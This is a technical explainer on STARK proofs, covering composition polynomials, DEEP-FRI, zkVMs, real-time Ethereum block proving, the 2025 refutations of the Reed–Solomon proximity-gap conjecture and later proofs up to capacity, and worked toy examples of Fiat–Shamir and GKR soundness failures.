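The prover could still compute C/Z at each of the 32 points and present the results as the values of a polynomial. Suppose a polynomial P of degree at most 1 matches some of these values. Then C − PZ is zero at the matching points and at the five trace points where the rule still holds. Since C − PZ has degree at most 7 and is not zero everywhere, it has at most seven zeros, so P matches at most two of the values. A single wrong row out of eight therefore makes at least 30 of the 32 values disagree with any such P.

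### Merging the constraints

Each boundary constraint gives a quotient as well. For instance, f(1) = 1 holds exactly when (f(x) − 1)/(x − 1) is a polynomial. Rather than test four quotients separately, the verifier sends random field elements a, b and c, and the prover merges the quotients into a *composition polynomial*:

H(x) = Q(x) + a · (f(x) − 1)/(x − 1) + b · (f(x) − 1)/(x − 64) + c · (f(x) − 21)/(x − 47)

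If a constraint fails, its quotient is a fraction that does not simplify to a polynomial, and H can be a polynomial only if several such fractions cancel. Once all but one of their coefficients are fixed, at most one value of the remaining coefficient makes the fractions cancel, so the probability of cancellation is at most 1/97. In practice the field is far larger. The prover commits to the values of H on the 32 points with a second Merkle tree.

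The rules of real programs often multiply columns together, which can give H a higher degree than the trace. The prover then splits H into parts of lower degree. LambdaClass' *Diving DEEP FRI in the STARK world* works through a pen-and-paper example in which the prover separates the even and odd powers of H, as FRI does.

### A check at a point outside the domain

The verifier still has to confirm that H comes from f. It could compare the two strings at random points of the domain. In the 2018 protocol, the verifier computed the quotient's values from those of f and tested both strings for low degree, but this made cheating easier than necessary.

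*On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on that version. The example uses a rule that each value must be one more than the value before it, all the way around a closed cycle. No trace can satisfy this rule, because a counter that goes up at every step does not return to its starting value. However, the quotient at x depends on f(gx) as well as f(x), so the prover can give the quotient any value at x by changing f(gx) alone. The prover fills every second position of its string from one low-degree polynomial, then chooses the values in between so that the quotient matches a second, unrelated low-degree polynomial. Both strings then match low-degree polynomials on the same half of the domain, so each query misses the fraud half of the time, however low the rate.

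The remedy comes from *DEEP-FRI* (2019), short for "Domain Extending for Eliminating Pretenders". The verifier picks a random point z outside both the trace points and the 32 domain points, and asks for f(z), f(gz), f(g²z) and H(z). This forces the prover to use one particular polynomial for each string. In the attack, the two polynomials are unrelated, so their values at z almost never satisfy the equation that should link them. According to *DEEP-FRI*, the change raises the soundness of this step (the probability of rejecting a bad proof) from a constant below 1/8 to one arbitrarily close to 1.

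To follow the check with numbers, leave out the boundary constraints, so that H is just Q, and let z = 10. Then gz = 58 and g²z = 26. An honest prover answers f(10) = 67, f(58) = 87, f(26) = 83 and Q(10) = 42. The verifier computes:

- C(10) = 83 − 87 − 67 = −71, which is 26 modulo 97
- Q(10) × Z(10) = 42 × 93, which is also 26

If the last row is 22, the three values of f become 91, 68 and 56, and C(10) is 91. A prover that offers 70 + 29x as the quotient has to answer 69 at x = 10, and 69 × 93 is 15 rather than 91, so the check fails. The prover could choose another polynomial of degree at most 1, but by the same root count as before, each choice passes for at most two of the 57 points the verifier may pick.

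### The final test with FRI

So far the verifier has checked only that the prover's answers are consistent with each other. To link them to the committed strings, it uses division again. The answer f(10) = 67 is correct exactly when (f(x) − 67)/(x − 10) is a polynomial. The verifier sends fresh random coefficients, the prover uses them to combine all four such quotients into one string, and they run FRI on that string.

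For each FRI query, the verifier opens f(x) and H(x) in the two Merkle trees, computes the merged value at x and follows the folds from there. If the merged string is close to a low-degree polynomial, then, except with small probability, f and H are too, and the answers at z are the true values of those polynomials. The equation at z then implies that every row obeys the rules. The BCS transformation turns the exchange into a single message.

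### What the verifier computes, and what it must know

Multiplying out Z(z) factor by factor would take as many steps as the program did. There is a shortcut, because the polynomial x^8 − 1 is zero at exactly the eight trace points. Removing the last two gives

Z(x) = (x^8 − 1)/((x − 75)(x − 47)).

For a trace of N rows, the verifier needs z^N, which takes log₂ N squarings, or 40 for a trillion rows. It evaluates each constraint only once, at z, however many rows the constraint covers. The rest of its work is FRI, where each query passes through about log N folds, each with a Merkle path of up to about log N hashes. Merkle paths make up most of the proof. The slides of StarkWare's *STARK 101* (2023) say that proof size and verification time grow as log² N, and proving time as N log N. Going from a million rows to a billion makes log² N a little more than twice as large, while the prover's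 work grows about 1,500 times.

This saving depends on the same few rules applying to every row. If a program had no loops and each step had its own rule, the verifier would take as long to read the program as to run it.

The verifier must also check exactly the intended statement, which the constraints define. Without the boundary constraints on the first two rows, a prover could start from 2 and 5, continue with 7, 12, 19, 31 and 50, and "prove" that the eighth number is 81, with every transition correct. The choice of field matters too. In a longer trace modulo 97, the twelfth Fibonacci number would be 47, because 144 and 47 are the same number in that field. Designers add further constraints to keep values within a safe range.

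### Virtual machines and StarkWare's provers

Writing constraints by hand for every new program would be slow and easy to get wrong. Most developers now use a *zkVM*, a virtual machine whose constraints describe a whole processor. Each row of the trace records the state of the processor, including which instruction it is executing. Suppose a column s is 1 for an addition and 0 for a multiplication. The single rule

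s(c − a − b) + (1 − s)(c − ab) = 0

then makes c the sum of a and b in the first case and their product in the second. Another rule, s(1 − s) = 0, prevents s from taking any other value.

The trace of a program in Cairo, StarkWare's language, has about 30 columns, according to LambdaClass' *STARKs Recap*. Many other zkVMs use RISC-V, an open instruction set with existing compilers, so they can run programs written in languages such as Rust.

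In a zkVM, the program is part of the statement, and the verifier usually identifies it by a hash. If the program has a bug, a valid proof confirms only that the buggy program produced the output. Errors in the machine's constraints are more dangerous, since they could let a prover justify a step that the processor would never take. The meeting notes for *L1-zkEVM breakout #07, August 12, 2026* mention tests of whether several zkVMs follow the RISC-V standard and an effort to prove formally that one of them does.

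StarkWare runs one of the oldest STARK deployments. Ben-Sasson and colleagues recount that its first prover, Stone, brought FRI into practical use. According to Starknet, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, Stone's successor, S-two, now proves every Starknet block. StarkWare's *Introducing S-two 2.0.0 for Developers* (2026) announced an open-source release that can prove a Cairo program with one command.

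*S-two Whitepaper* (Carmon, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) describes S-two, which works modulo the prime 2^31 − 1. Numbers of this size fit into a 32-bit word, so arithmetic is fast. But there are 2^31 − 2 nonzero numbers modulo this prime, and 2^31 − 2 is divisible by two only once, so they do not contain the large group of power-of-two size that FRI's repeated halving needs. S-two therefore takes its points from the circle x² + y² = 1. Modulo this prime, the circle has exactly 2^31 points, which form a group if we add their angles. Doubling the angle halves the number of points, as squaring does in ordinary FRI.

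Long computations also need *recursion*. The prover cuts a run into pieces and proves them in parallel. Because the verifier is a program, the prover can then prove that the verifier accepted all of these proofs, and has to send only this last proof to others. The time this adds depends on how hard the verifier's run is to prove. In StarkWare's *Minutes to Seconds* (2026), replacing a verifier written in Cairo with constraints designed for this one task reduced the time from about one minute to three seconds. An ordinary laptop can now do this work, which previously required a dedicated machine with a lot of memory.

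### Proving Ethereum blocks in real time

Ethereum adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, and every full node checks the block by re-executing all its transactions. With a proof, one machine could do the heavy computation and the others could check the result. Von Daniels (2026) explains in *EIP-8025*, an Ethereum Foundation proposal, that the checking time is roughly constant, so a block with ten times as much computation takes about as long to verify.

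The proof has to arrive before the next block. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) defined real-time proving as proving 99% of blocks within 10 seconds, on hardware that costs at most $100,000 and draws at most 10 kilowatts. It also required proofs no larger than 300 KiB, at least 128 bits of security and no trusted setup.

Two months earlier, the company Succinct had come close to the speed target, but with far more hardware. In Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube*, 93% of blocks took less than 12 seconds to prove, not counting the time needed to fetch blockchain state data. The tests ran on 200 Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics cards, according to The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving*. Together, the cards draw about 90 kilowatts at their rated power.

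The fastest published results since then are for OpenVM, a zkVM whose developers include the company Axiom. Yi Sun of Axiom reported them over six months:

- In January 2026, Sun (2026), in *Proving Ethereum in Real Time with OpenVM 2.0*, still missed the 10-second limit with 16 RTX 5090 cards.
- In April, Sun (2026), in *Faster Real-Time Proving with OpenVM 2.0 Beta*, met it with ten.
- In July, Sun (2026), in *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs*, met it with four, which have a combined power rating of about 2.3 kilowatts.

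| Date | Prover | Graphics cards | Average time | Time within which 99% of blocks finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | SP1 Hypercube | 200 RTX 4090 | 10.3 s | over 12 s |
| January 2026 | OpenVM 2.0 | 16 RTX 5090 | not given | 11.8 s |
| April 2026 | OpenVM 2.0 Beta | 10 RTX 5090 | 5.5 s | 10.0 s |
| April 2026 | OpenVM 2.0 Beta | 16 RTX 5090 | 4.7 s | 7.9 s |
| July 2026 | OpenVM 2.1 Preview | 4 RTX 5090 | 5.0 s | 9.7 s |
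| July 2026 | OpenVM 2.1 Preview | 16 RTX 5090 | 2.4 s | 3.7 s |

The OpenVM proofs are smaller than 300 kilobytes, but they provide 100 bits of security instead of 128. The July version is a preview, and Axiom does not recommend it for production. In April, proving a block cost about one cent on average, or roughly $72 for a full day of Ethereum blocks.

Despite those low prices, proving a program takes far more computation than running it. On CoreMark, a standard test program for small processors, the April version proved 19.4 million processor cycles per second on one RTX 5090. An ordinary processor core runs at about four billion cycles per second, so proving on one card is about 200 times slower than running the program on one core. The difference in computation is even larger, because the card does much more arithmetic per second than the core. With 64 cards, the rate rose to 964 million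 cycles per second, about 50 times the rate of one card.

Checking is fast by comparison, because most of it is the proximity test, which took the verifier only a few milliseconds in Arnon and colleagues' benchmarks. Checking a proof on the blockchain itself incurs a fee for every operation, measured in units called gas, so Sun also offers a wrapper that converts the proof into a form that takes 316,000 gas to check, about half a percent of the current block limit of 60 million. The wrapper uses Halo2, a proof system based on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break, so the wrapped proof loses the post-quantum security of the original.

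A fast average proving time is not enough if someone can deliberately build a block that is hard to prove. Von Daniels warns that proving such a block could take minutes, and supports a companion proposal to replace several of Ethereum's built-in functions that make this possible. Proofs also do not remove the time needed to move data. Neuder (2026) points out in *A native zkEVM scales bandwidth, not just execution* that if blocks grow along with the amount of computation, downloading them could take up the time saved on checking.

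In October 2026, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation tested OpenVM on Sepolia, one of Ethereum's test networks. The test produced more than 36,000 proofs on 16 cards, eight for each of two implementations of Ethereum's rules, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds*. Validators, the nodes that vote on new blocks, still execute every transaction themselves. Under the proposal von Daniels describes, they would keep doing so at first, with proofs as an optional extra check. A forged proof could let an attacker create tokens from nothing, as the Ethereum Foundation (2025) warned when it made security its priority for 2026.

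## The proximity-gap conjecture and its refutation

FRI would accept false claims if folding could turn a string far from the code into one close to it. Its error formula, (1 − δ)^t plus a small term for lucky challenges, holds only if this almost never happens, and researchers had proved that only for distances δ up to a certain limit. Many projects used parameters beyond the limit, relying on a conjecture that it almost never happens there either. Within two weeks in October and November 2025, three groups showed that the conjecture was false.

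### Lines of strings

FRI's fold uses a random coefficient to combine the even and odd parts of a polynomial, and a STARK merges its quotients in a similar way. In the simplest case, the prover fixes two strings f and g of n field elements, the verifier picks a random z from a field of q elements, and the test continues with f + zg. The q possible strings form a *line*.

A code has a *proximity gap* at distance δ if, on every line, either all the strings are within δ of the code or only a few are. *Optimal Proximity Gap for Folded Reed-Solomon Codes via Subspace Designs* (Jeronimo, Liu and Rajpal, 2026) defines "a few" as at most a fraction ε of the line, so ε bounds the probability of a lucky challenge.

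Proofs usually establish a stronger property called *correlated agreement*. Let Δ(f, C) be the fraction of positions at which f differs from the nearest codeword of the code C. Correlated agreement means that if the number of values of z with Δ(f + zg, C) ≤ δ is at least a, then there are codewords u and v and a set S of at least (1 − δ)n positions such that f = u and g = v everywhere on S. Then f + zg equals the codeword u + zv on S for every z, so every word on the line is within distance δ of C.

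In FRI, e and o take the place of f and g. If they match low-degree polynomials on S, those polynomials combine into one that matches the original string at both members of every pair in S. So if the original string is farther than δ from the code, counted in pairs, fewer than a of the q challenges bring its fold within δ of the code. The earlier argument with two challenges proves a weaker version of this for a = 2, because it only shows that the original string is within 2δ of the code. The conjecture concerned how large δ can be without such a loss.

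### The proved range and the conjectured one

For a Reed–Solomon code of rate ρ, a string has at most one codeword within half the minimum distance, which is about (1 − ρ)/2. Up to the *Johnson bound*, 1 − √ρ, it can have several, but only a short list. At the *capacity* bound, 1 − ρ, closeness is trivial, because a polynomial of low enough degree passes through any ρn of the string's n values, which puts every string that close to some codeword.

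The square root comes from an algorithm by Sudan, which Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi (2026) explain in *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity*. Suppose we want to find every polynomial p of degree below k that agrees with a given string in at least A positions. We look for a nonzero polynomial Q(x, y) that is zero at all n points of the string, using only terms x^a·y^r with a + kr < A. There are about A²/2k such terms, so if A²/2k exceeds n, there are more unknown coefficients than equations and a suitable Q exists. For each such p, Q(x, p(x)) has degree below A but at least A roots, so it is zero everywhere and y − p(x) is a factor of Q. Q has few factors. The method works for A above √(2kn). Guruswami and Sudan reduced this to √(kn), which is √ρ · n, by making Q vanish to a higher order at each point.

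In 2020, Ben-Sasson, Carmon, Ishai, Kopparty and Saraf ran this algorithm on a whole line at once, treating *z* as an unknown, and proved correlated agreement up to the Johnson bound with *a* proportional to *n*². They conjectured that correlated agreement holds up to capacity, with *a* still polynomial in *n*.

If we ignore lucky challenges and small safety margins, 100 bits of security take the following numbers of queries:

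| Rate | δ = (1 − ρ)/2 | Johnson bound | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 241 | 200 | 100 |
| 1/4 | 148 | 100 | 50 |
| 1/8 | 121 | 67 | 34 |

A query misses an error with probability √ρ at the Johnson bound and ρ at capacity, so the conjecture halved the number of queries at every rate.

### Three refutations

Diamond and Gruen (2025), in *On the Distribution of the Distances of Random Words*, measured how much of the space of all strings lies close to a code. For any fixed power c, they constructed Reed–Solomon codes for which this share exceeds n^c/q. A random line then contains more than n^c close strings on average, while two random strings hardly ever match codewords on the same large set of positions. The rates of these codes tend to zero as the codes get longer, and Diamond and Gruen suggested that the conjecture might still hold for rates above a fixed positive constant.

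In *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, Crites and Stewart (2025) disproved the correlated-agreement conjecture, a stronger version on which WHIR relied, and a conjecture from *DEEP-FRI* about the number of codewords near a string. Known results already implied that this last conjecture was false. The average string has about 2^(Hn) · q^(−ηn) codewords within distance 1 − ρ − η, where H measures the number of ways to choose the wrong positions and is about 1 at rate 1/2. If η is below H/log₂ q, this number is exponential in n. For a field of 2^128 elements and rate 1/2, the *DEEP-FRI* conjecture therefore fails within 1/128 of capacity. Crites and Stewart proposed replacement conjectures that stop at this new bound.

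Ben-Sasson and colleagues, including four of the five people who proposed the original conjecture, found failures much farther from capacity, but in fields of 2^m elements. In one family of codes with rate 1/16, nearly every challenge brings the combined string to distance 3/4 from the code, which is the Johnson bound, although f and g together are at least 7/8 away. A query then misses with probability 1/4 instead of 1/8. The construction works in a field of only about n² elements, far smaller than the fields practical systems use for their challenges. Similar examples exist in fields of about n^τ elements for any whole number τ, but at rate 2^-(τ+2). For strings of about two million values and a field of 2^128 elements, τ would be about 6 and the rate 1/256.

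### A counterexample modulo 17

Ben-Sasson and colleagues also constructed examples in fields closer to those used in practice. A small version can be built on the eight points from the FRI example, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 15, 13 and 9 modulo 17. Let f = x⁴ and g = x³, and let the code consist of polynomials of degree at most 2, so the rate is 3/8.

Multiplying out (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 4)(x − 8) gives x⁴ − 15x³ plus terms of degree at most 2, because the coefficient of x³ is minus the sum of the roots. Since −15 is 2 modulo 17, the string x⁴ + 2x³ agrees with a polynomial of degree 2 at the four points 1, 2, 4 and 8. Similarly, for any four evaluation points, x⁴ + zx³ agrees with a polynomial of degree at most 2 at those points when z is minus their sum. Choosing one number from each of the pairs ±1, ±2, ±4 and ±8 produces every nonzero sum modulo 17, and the points 1, 16, 2 and 15 sum to zero. So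 for all 17 values of z, the string x⁴ + zx³ is within 1/2 of the code. But x³ agrees with a polynomial of degree at most 2 in at most three positions, so f and g together are at least 5/8 away.

These are the even and odd parts of x⁸ + x⁷, so a prover can submit that polynomial's values on the 16 nonzero points modulo 17 to FRI. Every challenge is lucky for the prover, who answers with the nearest codeword, and each query passes with probability 1/2 instead of 3/8. With 100 queries, this gives 100 bits of security instead of the expected 141.

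In larger fields, the number of subset sums limits this method. A group of b points has at most 2^b subset sums, so producing every element of a field of about 2^124 elements takes at least 124 points, and the gap between the distances shrinks as 1/b. For the field of (2^31 − 1)^4 elements, Ben-Sasson and colleagues used 248 points, and replacing x with a power of x extends their construction to longer strings. Every challenge then brings the combined string within 0.5 of the code, although f and g together are at least 0.504 away. Over 100 queries, this difference amounts to about one bit of security.

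Their general result for prime fields depends on an unproved assumption about sums of this kind. Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck (2026), in *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity*, avoided this assumption by proving a new lemma about sums of roots of unity. They used the lemma to refute the original conjecture for the prime fields and multiplicative groups on which FRI usually runs. Their examples lie below capacity by an amount proportional to 1/log n, so they approach capacity as the strings get longer.

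### The link to list decoding

Counting the codewords near a string is the *list-decoding* problem. As of 2025, nobody had improved on the Johnson bound for ordinary Reed–Solomon codes with given evaluation points since Guruswami and Sudan's work in 1999. Crites and Stewart, as well as Ben-Sasson and colleagues, proved that proximity gaps with a small enough error beyond the Johnson bound would also solve this older problem.

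The argument uses the same kind of quotient as a STARK. Suppose a string c has more than q codewords nearby. Pick a point α outside the domain at which these codewords take many different values, and let f = c/(x − α) and g = −1/(x − α). For any z, the combined string f + zg is (c − z)/(x − α). If a nearby codeword comes from a polynomial v with v(α) = z, then (v − z)/(x − α) is also a low-degree polynomial, and it matches the combined string wherever v matches c. So every value that the codewords take at α gives a close string on the line. But g is far from every codeword, because P(x) · (x − α) = −1 has few solutions for any low-degree P. Ben-Sasson and colleagues showed that at least q/2n challenges are lucky for a suitable α, so a random challenge is lucky with probability at least 1/2n, however large the field is.

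### Longer proofs

In *Proximity Gaps*, a post for the firm ZK Security, Mohnblatt (2025) estimated how adjusting to the refutations would affect performance. If designers move back to the proved range, proof size and verification time roughly double. If they stay just below the refuted region, both grow by at most 2–3%. The prover's work hardly changes in either case, because it depends mainly on the rate.

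By the query formula, with rate 1/2 and a field of 2^128 elements, lowering δ from 1/2 to 1/2 − 1/128 raises the number of queries needed for 100 bits of security from 100 to 103. The lower δ still has no security proof, and new counterexamples could show that it is unsafe.

In the same week, Ben-Sasson and colleagues lowered the upper bound on the number of lucky challenges, for distances up to the Johnson bound, from order n² to order n. Ignoring constant factors, this adds about 25 bits of security against lucky challenges for strings of 2^25 values. Some systems whose fields were too small for the old bound can now use distances near the Johnson bound with proven security.

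### Lost guarantees and working attacks

A counterexample to the conjecture is a pair of strings that fold to something close to a codeword more often than the conjecture allows. To forge a proof, an attacker must also make such strings arise from a false claim about a program and then pass all the queries. Diamond and Gruen concluded that many deployed systems may be less secure than their designers assumed, which is a weaker claim than saying that someone can break them.

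The closest thing to an attack in these papers is a prover strategy that Ben-Sasson and colleagues found against the toy STARK whose counter must go up at every step around a closed cycle. The strategy works even when the verifier checks a point outside the domain, provided that some string has more than q codewords within distance γ. The prover starts from that string, waits for the verifier's point, and answers using whichever nearby codeword fits. With probability of order 1/n, its strings end up within (1 + γ)/2 of the code, and a larger field does not reduce this probability.

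At rate 1/16, if such a string existed at the Johnson bound, the prover would reach a distance of 7/8 instead of 15/16. Each query would then add three bits of security instead of four, so 32 queries would give 96 bits instead of 128. The prover would still have to pass those queries, and would gain nothing if the only suitable strings were close to capacity.

### Ethereum's targets and the Proximity Prize

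The Ethereum Foundation responded by asking for proved security. According to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed*, it accepts 100 bits as an interim step. By the end of 2026 it wants 128 bits of provable security, proofs of at most 300 kilobytes and a formal security argument for how each system combines its proofs recursively. Doubling the number of queries makes the size limit harder to meet, so theorems that prove the same security with fewer queries would have practical value.

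The Foundation also offers a Proximity Prize of one million dollars for settling the open questions set out in *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026). One of the main problems concerns *mutual correlated agreement*, the stronger property that WHIR needs. This property requires that, for all but a few challenges z, whenever a codeword is close to f + zg, there is a codeword that matches f and a codeword that matches g at every position where the original codeword matches f + zg.

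One way around the problem is to change the code. Goyal and Guruswami (2025), in *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes*, proved mutual correlated agreement up to capacity for folded Reed–Solomon codes, which treat several consecutive values as one symbol. They proved the same for ordinary Reed–Solomon codes with randomly chosen evaluation points. Jeronimo and colleagues independently proved proximity gaps up to capacity for the folded codes. FRI needs a highly structured set of points, so the result for random points doesn't cover it.

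Two papers by Chai and Fan (2026) claim progress on ordinary codes but achieve less than their titles suggest. *FRI Soundness Above the Johnson Bound via Threshold Halving* uses the old argument that loses a factor of two, and obtains a miss probability of 1 − δ/2 per query. For δ below capacity, this is always more than (1 + ρ)/2, which is more than √ρ, so the bound never allows fewer queries than the proved range does. *Action–Orbit FRI Soundness Above the Johnson Radius* claims a rigorous bound and proofs half as long, but for general inputs the result depends on an unproved conjecture.

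A group of AI agents also worked on the problem. In the ArkLib campaign's *The Million-Dollar Window* (2026), they reported exact thresholds for several codes and refutations of 28 proposed approaches, with Lean checking the proofs. The range between the Johnson bound and capacity remained open at the rates used in practice.

In August, the Ethereum Foundation launched better.codes, a public contest it describes in *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026). Participants use their own AI agents to try to raise the proved security of one fixed Reed–Solomon problem to 128 bits. A program confirms that each submission proves exactly the required statement, and Lean checks the proof. Accepted proofs become public, so the next agent can build on them.

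### Proofs up to capacity in September 2026

For a code of length 262,144 and rate 1/2, a contest submission by a user called nasqret limited the number of codewords within 76,790 positions of any string, about ten positions beyond the Johnson bound. In *Algorithmic List Decoding of Reed–Solomon Codes up to Capacity*, Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues call it the first meaningful step beyond that bound for a specific set of points. With help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they developed the idea into an algorithm that works up to capacity for low rates over prime fields.

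Their algorithm adds the derivatives of the unknown polynomial p as extra variables in Q. The decoder is not given the derivatives' values, but Taylor's formula relates them to p, and using this relation adds more unknowns than equations. This gives a differential equation that every sufficiently close p must satisfy, and an earlier algorithm by Kopparty lists its solutions.

Jeronimo (2026), in *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*, extended the method to all rates and to mutual correlated agreement. For any fixed margin γ > 0, at most n^C challenges are bad at each distance up to 1 − ρ − γ, where C depends only on γ. This holds for any long enough code over a prime field, with any set of evaluation points. Harsha and colleagues then published a simpler proof of both results that also covers extensions of the prime field of size p, provided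 p > k. One example is the field of (2^31 − 1)^4 elements when k < 2^31 − 1.

These theorems prove a version of the conjecture in which the margin stays fixed as the code gets longer, and the exponent C may be larger for smaller margins. They are consistent with the counterexamples, which either use fields of 2^m elements or approach capacity as the code gets longer.

These results do not yet justify the shorter proofs. Jeronimo does not claim that the constants are practical. If the exponent C were 10, a code of length 2^20 could have 2^200 bad challenges, more than all the elements in a field of size 2^128. Reducing the error to 2^-128 would take a field of size 2^328. The largest safe distance for a code and field of practical size is also still unknown.

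Researchers are still improving the estimates near the Johnson bound. In November 2026, Chiesa and Weissenberg showed in *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* that if the agreement between the strings and the codewords must not shrink, the worst-case probability of a lucky challenge is at least of order n/q. Allowing the agreement to shrink by a single position is enough to bring the probability below that order.

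## When the cryptography around the proof fails

The refuted proximity-gap conjecture concerned the mathematics of a test. A deployed succinct argument has three layers, and each can fail while the other two hold:

- The *information-theoretic proof* is the interactive oracle proof itself. Its soundness error limits every prover, however powerful, provided that the prover cannot alter its strings and the challenges are random.
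- The *cryptography* supplies those two conditions. Hashes or other commitments stand in for unalterable strings, and the Fiat–Shamir transformation stands in for a live verifier's challenges.
- The *statement* consists of the constraints, the program they describe and the claimed input and output. A valid proof confirms this statement and nothing else.

A stronger hash function cannot repair a wrong soundness bound, and neither can supply a missing constraint.

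### The measured security of non-interactive FRI

In *On the Concrete Security of Non-Interactive FRI* (2024), Block and Tiwari calculated how much security FRI kept after the Fiat–Shamir transformation, using parameters from systems in use or close to launch. If the best known attacks are the best possible, the parameters came within one bit of their security targets. For all but one set of parameters, the provable security was 21 to 63 bits below this conjectured level. With a 21-bit shortfall, the proof rules out only attackers with about two million times less computing power than the designers had in mind.

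Much of such a gap arises because each query adds twice as many bits at capacity as at the Johnson bound. At rate 1/8, for example, 40 queries give 120 bits at capacity and 60 at the Johnson bound. Many systems also require *proof of work*. Before learning the query positions, the prover must find a number that, hashed together with the conversation so far, gives an output starting with, say, 20 zero bits. Each offline retry then takes about a million times as much computation, which adds 20 bits to both figures.

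Block and Tiwari found a gap in the security proofs but no way to forge a proof, and they published parameters that provably give 100 bits of security. Their conjectured and provable figures are both now out of date. The 2025 counterexamples undermined the conjectured figure near capacity, and the better bound on lucky challenges raised the provable one.

### Leaving the claim out of the hash

The Fiat–Shamir transformation is safe only if the hash covers everything the prover could still change, but programmers sometimes leave out the claim being proved. The small STARK modulo 97, which proves the eighth number in a Fibonacci sequence, illustrates the problem.

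Suppose the challenges depend on the Merkle roots but not on the claimed output v. The prover commits to the correct trace f, but in place of the correct composition polynomial it commits to H = 0. Let the hashes give the coefficients a = 2, b = 3 and c = 5 and the outside point z = 10. The value v enters the verifier's calculation only here:

H(10) = 42 + 2 · 72 + 3 · 85 + 5 · (67 − v)/(10 − 47)

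At 10, the transition quotient is 42, the first two boundary quotients are 72 and 85, and f is 67. The left side is 0, so the prover solves for v, gets 24, and announces 24 as the eighth number, although the correct answer is 21. The proof passes every check because both committed strings are low-degree polynomials and the answers at z are their true values.

In a large field, the false output is a random number that the prover cannot choose. But if the claim contains several numbers, the prover can choose all but one. In 2022 the security firm Trail of Bits found mistakes of this kind in several implementations of the proof systems PlonK and Bulletproofs. The fix is to hash the whole claim, as the BCS transformation does in its first step.

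### A program that computes its own challenges

*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) describes an attack on a standard protocol that can fail even when programmers hash everything they should. The protocol is based on GKR, which Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum designed to check a circuit layer by layer. The prover commits only to the witness. The sum-check protocol turns a claim about the circuit's outputs into a claim about a random point in the layer below, and this repeats down to the committed witness. Not committing to the intermediate values saves the prover a lot of work, but it also makes the attack possible.

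A simplified version uses a circuit with two outputs, and the prover falsely claims that both are 0. The verifier treats the outputs as the heights of a straight line at 0 and 1. It derives a challenge r from the hash of the claim and the witness's Merkle root, then asks for a proof that the line has height 0 at r. A line that is not zero everywhere is zero at one point at most, so a random r would almost certainly expose the false claim.

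The attacker, however, designs the circuit to do the following:

1. It computes the Merkle root of its own witness.
2. It hashes this root together with the claim, which gives r.
3. It outputs r and r − 1.

The outputs r and r − 1 are never both 0, so the claim is false for every witness. But the line through them is r − x, which is zero at x = r. If r is 10, for example, the outputs are 10 and 9, and the line's value at 10 is 0. The prover can follow the rest of the protocol honestly, because everything it still has to show is true. Including the circuit's description in the hash does not prevent the attack, because the attacker can put a hash of the description into the witness, where the circuit can read it.

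A version of the attack exists for every hash function, and it does not require a collision or any other weakness in the function. The attack is impossible in the random oracle model, because no circuit made of additions and multiplications can compute a random oracle, whereas a modest circuit can compute a real hash function. The theorems in that model remain correct, but they do not cover real hash functions.

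For any circuit and any desired output, Khovratovich and colleagues constructed a second circuit that computes the same function, together with an accepted proof that it produces the desired output. Testing the second circuit on every possible input would therefore reveal nothing wrong.

The attack applies to GKR-based arguments of this type, including some that companies use, when the attacker can influence the circuit. It does not carry over directly to STARKs, because a STARK prover commits to the whole trace, including intermediate values. A trace that computed its own Merkle root would have to contain that root, and changing the trace to include it would change the root again. This circularity blocks the known attack but does not rule out others.

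In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Schneier considers the vulnerable situations highly contrived and does not expect practical attacks. That is reasonable where the verifier's side writes the program, but less reassuring for a service that proves programs submitted by strangers, who can write whatever contrived program an attack requires.

One repair is to derive the challenges from a hash that is too deep for the permitted circuits to compute, and another is to restrict the circuits themselves. Both conflict with recursion, which requires the prover to prove the verifier's own hashing. Designers of recursive systems often choose hash functions such as Poseidon because circuits can compute them efficiently.

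### The cryptanalysis of autumn 2026

Many proof systems commit to data with elliptic curves instead of hash trees, which makes the proofs much shorter. Points on such a curve can be added together. Epoch AI's *The Elliptic-Curve Discrete Logarithm Problem (ECDLP)* defines the *discrete logarithm problem* as finding n given a point P and the point Q = nP. A prover can commit to two numbers a and b by sending the point aP + bQ. Anyone who knows n can open this commitment to a different pair, a + n and b − 1, because (a + n)P + (b − 1)Q is the same point. P and Q are public and stay the same for every proof, so solving the problem once would allow any number of forgeries.

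In late October 2026, Akshima, Kiltz and other researchers in Bochum posted an algorithm for computing discrete logarithms on elliptic curves with ordinary computers. It builds on the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Its expected running time is 2^O(b/(log b)^(1/4)) for a curve over a prime field of b bits, according to kjfriedo's Slovak news item *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*. The best general methods until then took exponential time, or about 2^128 operations for P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve.

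The new running time is *subexponential*, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than any constant multiple of b, but the formula omits a constant factor in the exponent. If that factor were 1 and the logarithm were base 2, the algorithm would take about 2^152 steps at 256 bits, more than the old method, and would be faster only above 65,536 bits.

In November, Liu, Zhang and Ren posted a version that uses no randomness. *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, 菅野's Japanese analysis of their paper, applies the procedure to P-256 and finds that one exhaustive search inside it already takes far more work than the old attack. The analysis therefore keeps the estimate of about 128 bits of security for P-256, but does not rule out a faster way to do this step.

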